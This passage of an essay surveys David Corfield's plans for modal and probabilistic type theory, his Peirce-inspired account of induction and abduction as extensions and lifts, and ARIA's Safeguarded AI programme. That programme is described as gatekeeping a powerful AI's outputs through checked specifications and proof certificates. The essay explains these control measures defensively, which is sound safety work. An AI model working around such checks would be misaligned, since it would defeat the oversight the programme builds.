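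**Probabilistic type theory** would replace bare possibility with probability. Most versions use an operation that maps a space to the collection of probability distributions on it. Corfield wants to use it to address the paradox of the ravens. In predicate logic, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe appears to support the claim that all ravens are black. Corfield argues that "non-black" makes sense only relative to a type. If the type is birds, shoes are excluded. This reduces the paradox but doesn't remove it, because white swans are still non-black birds that aren't ravens.

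**Temporal type theory** would turn the book's sketch of instants and intervals into a proper theory. A 2017 system by Patrick Schultz and Spivak can already express the main temporal logics, including metric temporal logic, which measures how long things take. The book's "will hold at some time" can require only that a valve close eventually, whereas metric temporal logic can require it to close within five seconds. Corfield also planned to specify the shape of time, such as whether the future branches.

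**Equivariant type theory** concerns reasoning in which a group of symmetries acts on everything, as in the book's example of three balls in a row. The new material would cover perception, such as how people recognise a tune in another key, and Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the equations of motion to conservation laws.

Most of this list would be useful for describing machines and their surroundings, but the proposal presents it as a plan of study. In each part, Corfield plans to explain other people's systems first, which he calls the low-risk portion, and then draw bolder philosophical connections.

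In March 2022, Corfield was still choosing between two outlines for a sequel, according to his notes, *MHTT2*. One updates the 2020 book chapter by chapter and adds a chapter on Friedman. The other has four parts: metaphysics and language; learning, probability and causality; the philosophy of mathematics; and physics. The notes also mention a Leverhulme application, which may be the proposal just described. His nLab page for the 2020 book, last revised in January 2022, lists three corrections and a plan to add reflections on each chapter.

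No sequel seems to have appeared by December 2026. The incomplete bibliography at Philosophie.ch ends with the 2020 book. Corfield has instead taken up some of the planned topics, notably graded modality, probability and causality, in his work for ARIA.

### Dependent types at seventeen million lines

In his May 2024 slides, Corfield cited Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a sign of what dependent type theory can do. A much larger test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after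 several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is short when written as a type:

∏(s : ℂ) (ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, … → Re(s) = 1/2)

In words, every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has real part one half. Nothing in this line needs a dependent type beyond the "for every", and first-order logic over a suitable set theory could express it too. The proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, a result that Michael Rubinstein confirmed with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). There the dependence is plain:

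N : PositiveInteger, χ : Character(N), s : ℂ

The available characters χ, which are certain periodic functions on the whole numbers, depend on the choice of N.

The certified proof shows that a language with dependent types can support a proof of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read, and that a machine can check it without relying on the author, human or AI. It doesn't show that dependent types were necessary. In 2014, Thomas Hales and colleagues finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, using HOL Light and Isabelle, proof assistants whose logic has no dependent types.

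Alpöge's proof doesn't support the rest of Corfield's language either. Lean's logic rules out univalence, so the proof can't have used it. In those slides, Corfield answers that homotopy type theory offers two things beyond Lean, a direct way of reasoning about spaces up to deformation and guidance in building new mathematical theories. Because the proof was written in Lean, it used neither. The hypothesis also doesn't involve possibility, permission or the future, so proving it didn't test modal operators.

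Corfield quotes Ranta as saying that mathematics offers "laboratory conditions" for studying language because mathematicians can agree completely on what each word means. They agree, for example, on the definition of the zeta function. Engineers who want to prove that a machine is safe first have to agree on what "safe" means, and then find out whether their description of the machine is true.

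## The ARIA work on world models, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the British research agency ARIA invited mathematicians and computer scientists to design a language in which people, and later AI systems, could describe a part of the world and state what must not happen in it. This was the first step in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by David Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) compares the plan to a box around a genie. Someone gives a powerful AI system a precisely stated problem, and its answer gets out only if it passes the box's check.

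ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), required the theory teams to work out the syntax (rules for building expressions) and semantics (the mathematical objects the expressions stand for) of a language. People would use this language to define world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. A proof certificate is an easily checked argument that a controller meets its specification in a given world model.

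In the greenhouse example, the world model is the rule for how the heater changes the temperature. Safe(x, u) is the specification, the function that switches the heater is the controller, and the proofs it returns are the certificate. But ARIA wanted the same language to cover differential equations, systems that change at random and even large language models. It also wanted engineers to be able to change one component without redoing the whole proof.

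### Where probability comes in

ARIA warned applicants that it was unlikely to fund approaches that seriously conflicted with probability or causal modelling. Under ARIA's safety standard, a world model should define a class of probabilistic models, because nobody knows the exact probabilities. A system counts as safe if, in every model in the class, the probability of harm stays below a limit that society has chosen.

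Suppose the greenhouse has two heaters, the plants freeze only if both fail on the same night, and the limit is one in a thousand. Each heater fails on between 1% and 3% of nights. The specification is

∏(m : Model) (Pr(Freeze in m) ≤ 1/1000)

If the heaters fail independently in every model, the probability that both fail is at most 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and the greenhouse passes. If the class also includes models in which one power cut stops both heaters, the probability can reach 0.03, which is thirty times the limit.

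The book's language handles the outer layer well. The ∏ is Corfield's "necessarily", with models in place of worlds, and it needs no probabilities for the models themselves. The language lacks the inner layer, the probabilities of outcomes within each model. Its "possibly" can express that the plants freeze in some outcome, but not how likely that outcome is. Lean's mathematical library defines probability inside dependent type theory, but the modal operators would add nothing to that definition.

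Graded modalities might help here, with ◇ₚA meaning "A happens with probability at most p". If ◇ₚA and ◇ᵣB hold, then "A or B" happens with probability at most p + r, whether or not A and B are independent. An engineer could then add up the risks of separate components without a joint model of all of them, though the total may overstate the risk.

ARIA's theorists were discussing related ideas before the call. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024), an account of a workshop in March 2024, lists a session on modal logics with probabilistic statements about time. Participants also raised the use of dependent sums to track versions of a model, and asked whether temporal type theory, one of the six systems in Corfield's proposal, could be extended to random processes. Corfield's interests therefore overlapped with the programme's, though the report does not credit his book.

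### Corfield's project

ARIA funded Corfield for a project called "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". According to the description on ARIA's website, quoted in Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), the project would "overcome the limitations of traditional philosophical formalisms". Corfield was to explore graded modal logic, type theory and causality with the other theory teams, and to develop conceptual tools for the programme. Neither homotopy nor the book appears in the description.

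Tom Leinster asked Corfield in a February 2025 comment on Baez's post what working with ARIA had been like. Leinster was suspicious of the agency, partly for its management-speak and partly because it seemed to have military links. Corfield replied that he had seen nothing troubling and that the work had largely been "the great fun" of talking with other category theorists. He was learning about graded monads, a way of tracking quantities such as resource use in a program, and "reserving time for some Peirce".

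The project's main public output was about Peirce. Corfield spoke about Peirce at the Topos Institute's Oxford office on 20 February 2025. In notes dated 30 July, *Charles Peirce, Inference and Category Theory*, Corfield (2025) calls the work very much in progress and says he first had the idea in 2017, so ARIA gave him time to develop the idea but did not prompt it.

### Three ways to complete a triangle

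Charles Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher, divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, the search for an explanation. Corfield repeats Peirce's example of a bag of beans on his wiki page *deduction, induction, abduction*. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans are from the bag, we deduce that these beans are white. If these beans are from the bag and are white, we may conclude by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. If these beans are white and all the beans in the bag are white, we may guess by abduction that these beans came from the bag.

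Let A be these beans, B the beans in the bag and C the white things. The three possible maps, f from A to B, g from B to C and h from A to C, form a triangle that should commute, meaning that f followed by g equals h. Each kind of inference is a search for one of these maps given the other two.

| Inference | Given | Sought | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | f and g | h | composition |
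| Induction | f and h | g | extension of h along f |
| Abduction | g and h | f | lift of h through g |

Composition always has exactly one answer. The other two operations may have many or none, which small examples (not Corfield's) make easy to see.

In an example of induction, an inspector tests valves 1, 2 and 5 of the five along a pipe and labels them sound, sound and leaky. A is the set of tested valves, B is the set of all five, and C is the set of the two labels, sound and leaky. An extension labels all five valves and agrees with the inspector on the tested ones. Valves 3 and 4 can each have either label, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 extensions.

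In an example of abduction, a machine loses pressure on Monday, overheats on Tuesday and loses pressure again on Wednesday. A leak or a failed pump would explain low pressure, and a blocked vent or a broken fan would explain overheating. A is now the set of days, B the set of four faults and C the set of two symptoms. The map g sends each fault to its symptom, and h sends each day to the symptom seen that day. A lift assigns to each day a fault that would have caused that day's symptom. Each day has two candidate faults, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lifts.

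### Explanations and controllers

The second calculation multiplies the number of choices for each day, just as the number of contingency plans in the ambulance example was a product over worlds. A lift is in fact an element of a dependent product:

∏(a : Day) Σ(b : Fault) (g(b) = h(a))

An element of this type is a function that takes a day and returns a fault, with a proof that the fault would cause that day's symptom. The greenhouse specification was

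∏(x : State) Σ(u : Action) Safe(x, u)

The type of explanations has the same form as the type of controllers, with days in place of states, faults in place of actions and "would cause this symptom" in place of "is safe". A program that searches for elements of such types could therefore look for both in the same way.

This comparison with specifications is close to a remark in Corfield's notes, though he doesn't draw it himself. Using a diagram of Awodey's, he observes that an element of a type in a context is itself a lift, and adds, "To produce a term of a type may be to explain." In the greenhouse, there is a map that sends each pair of a state and a safe action for it back to the state. A correct controller goes the other way, from every state to one of its pairs, so it is a lift through that map.

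Extensions fit the pattern too. Each valve has a type of acceptable labels, which are those that agree with every test of that valve. A tested valve has one acceptable label and an untested valve has two, so the product has 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 elements, which are the extensions. If two inspectors had tested valve 5 and disagreed, it would have no acceptable label, so there would be no extensions.

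Any element of the greenhouse type will keep the temperature in range, so it doesn't matter which one a search finds first. Diagnosis is different, because all eight lifts account for the machine's symptoms but at most one describes what went wrong. A proof checker can confirm that a diagnosis fits the observations, but not that it is true.

### Choosing among the candidates

Corfield acknowledges this problem. He writes that it is "all too easy to devise a lift" and gives the example of someone who blames witchcraft for a disease among their cattle. He suggests several ways to narrow the choice of lifts.

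One way to test a proposed explanation is to derive a further consequence from it and check that. If we know that all the beans in the bag are large, we can check whether these beans are large. A leak in the machine would leave the floor wet, so a dry floor on Monday rules out a leak that day and leaves only four of the eight lifts. As Corfield grants, we can usually test only some of the predictions, so an explanation that passes may still be wrong. For an extension, the equivalent is to take a fresh sample. Testing valve 3 would cut the four extensions to two.

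Another suggestion is to choose by a rule. The nearest-neighbour method, a standard machine learning technique, gives each untested valve the label of the closest tested one. Valve 3 is next to valve 2, so it counts as sound, and valve 4 is next to valve 5, so it counts as leaky. This leaves only one extension. For lifts, one can decide in advance on a usual fault for each symptom, such as a leak for low pressure and a blocked vent for overheating. This leaves only one lift, with a leak on Monday and Wednesday and a blocked vent on Tuesday. But either rule can mislead. Neighbouring valves may differ in age, and Corfield warns that a small sample may not represent the whole.

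Corfield also wants explanations to use robust laws, citing his book. For example, a stone drops whether it is rainy or sunny, Tuesday or Wednesday. In chapter 4, he follows Robert Brandom in connecting necessity with this kind of invariance. Suppose a law specifies whether a stone and a balloon each rise or fall in each of three kinds of weather. There are 2⁶ = 64 such laws, but only 2² = 4 give the same results in all three. Requiring invariance therefore removes most of the candidates, provided that someone has chosen the right circumstances to vary. The wind, for example, might affect the balloon.

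The notes connect this to counterfactuals in a single line about peeling back the context, the method that the book applies to "had I taken an aspirin this morning". *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised thesis for the ARIA programme (May 2026), gives an example of a specification that involves a counterfactual, an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Corfield's method could be used to set up the comparison by removing the controller's actions from the context, keeping everything that came before them, and continuing without the controller. The method doesn't supply the probabilities, and neither Corfield nor Ammann makes this connection.

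The notes discuss probability mainly through a long quotation from Lawvere, who considered triangles that can't be completed exactly. Suppose a faulty greenhouse thermometer shows the same reading at 10 degrees and at 30. The heater must be on at 10 and off at 30, so no function from readings to actions is right in both cases. Lawvere proposes looking for the statistically best decision. Corfield similarly treats fitting a statistical model as a lift from the observed frequencies back to the parameters that would produce them. This part of the notes is closest to what ARIA asked for, but it is a sketch, with no worked example of a specification.

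### Capucci's version

Matteo Capucci, a category theorist whom ARIA also funds, took up the idea before either of them had ARIA funding. *Induction is induction* (Capucci, February 2024) proposed using the right Kan extension to pick one extension out of many. This is a construction from category theory that Capucci describes as containing only what the data justify.

Capucci's main example is mathematical induction. The right Kan extension turns a property φ of the whole numbers into a property that, once true, stays true for every larger number. It is true at k exactly when φ holds at k and at every number after it. If φ holds at 3, fails at 4 and holds from 5 onwards, the Kan extension is true only from 5 onwards. It leaves out the isolated case at 3, so it is a cautious approximation of φ rather than an exact extension. But if φ always passes from each number to the next, nothing is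 left out, and a single case φ(b) is enough to establish φ for every number from b onwards, which is the principle of proof by induction.

As Capucci admits, this is far from how people fit curves to data, and a realistic version would have to deal with quantities. Corfield's notes quote a result that partly addresses this, from another of Capucci's papers, *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*. The paper shows that argmax, the operation of picking the options with the highest score, is a kind of lift. It also shows that the same definition in a quantitative logic gives softmax, which neural networks use to turn scores into probabilities. An explanation could then be the best-scoring candidate or a probability distribution over all the candidates.

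Capucci's own ARIA project is about specification languages. It aims to classify the many logics people use to reason about complex systems and to make those logics work together. The published description doesn't mention extensions or lifts.

### The programme changes direction

By late 2025 AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected when he designed the programme. ARIA had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI systems in the new language. Dalrymple cancelled this plan because general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, as he explains in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to the language and its tools. It also widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware. The leading candidate for a demonstration was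 a formally verified firewall.

Eight days before Dalrymple, Baez wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that "all but a few teams have been cut off from the main project" and could now do whatever they wanted. Dalrymple doesn't mention any theory teams leaving. Many teams had been designing formalisms, and David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to combine them, which Baez considered a huge job. The remaining work had three parts: software for programming with category theory, Myers's general framework for building systems out of smaller ones, and example applications. Myers, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole by September 2026. Baez was watching from outside and apologised for any errors, but he had spoken to several of the people involved.

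Baez doesn't say what happened to Corfield, but in August 2026 the project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still showed his project as active, along with Capucci's and 13 others. Seven were closed. An active project isn't necessarily part of the main work, and Jade Master's original project is closed even though Baez names Master as the builder of one of the applications.

No language based on modal homotopy type theory appears in ARIA's call, project list or revised thesis. The themes ARIA welcomed in 2024 included string diagrams, fibrations and probabilistic temporal logics, but not homotopy type theory. Ammann's thesis is a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations", and dependent type theory appears in it only as one contribution of proof assistants. In his June 2024 slides, *Philosophy and Innovation*, Corfield says he would be keen for a variety of modal homotopy type theory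 to feature in AI, though he was thinking of quantum computing.

The book could have influenced the programme through two people, though neither connection shows that it did. Dominic Orchard, who told Corfield how graded type theory covers Goble's and Fine's logics, has an active ARIA project with Vineet Rajani on modal types for probabilistic programs. Myers, who designed the programme's central framework, knows homotopy type theory well, having co-written a paper on quantum computing in it.

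### Control and emergence

Corfield continued to speak at the Topos Institute in Oxford. His 5 March abstract in *Categorical systems theory* (Corfield, 2026) is for an informal session on control and emergence, which are much closer to the programme's work than Peirce is. The Topos Institute's *Oxford Seminar* list gives no title for his talk of 9 October 2026.

Control concerns how inputs regulate what a system does. Engineers often prove that a system is stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles, as energy does in a swinging pendulum with friction. Corfield distinguishes stability under any outside disturbance from stability under a chosen input. In the book's notation, which the abstract doesn't use, "any" becomes a dependent product and "chosen" a dependent sum. For the greenhouse, let V(x) be the distance of the temperature x from 20 degrees.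 The claim that some input always brings the temperature closer is

∏(x : State, x ≠ 20) Σ(u : Action) (V(next(x, u)) < V(x))

The controller from the greenhouse example satisfies it, since the controller heats below 20 and cools above. This has the same form as the safety specification and the search for a diagnosis.

Corfield uses "emergence" for cases in which a whole system behaves differently from the combined behaviours of its parts. For example, two programs may each run well alone but freeze when connected, because each is waiting for the other to send a message. Certifying a large system component by component requires knowing when this can happen.
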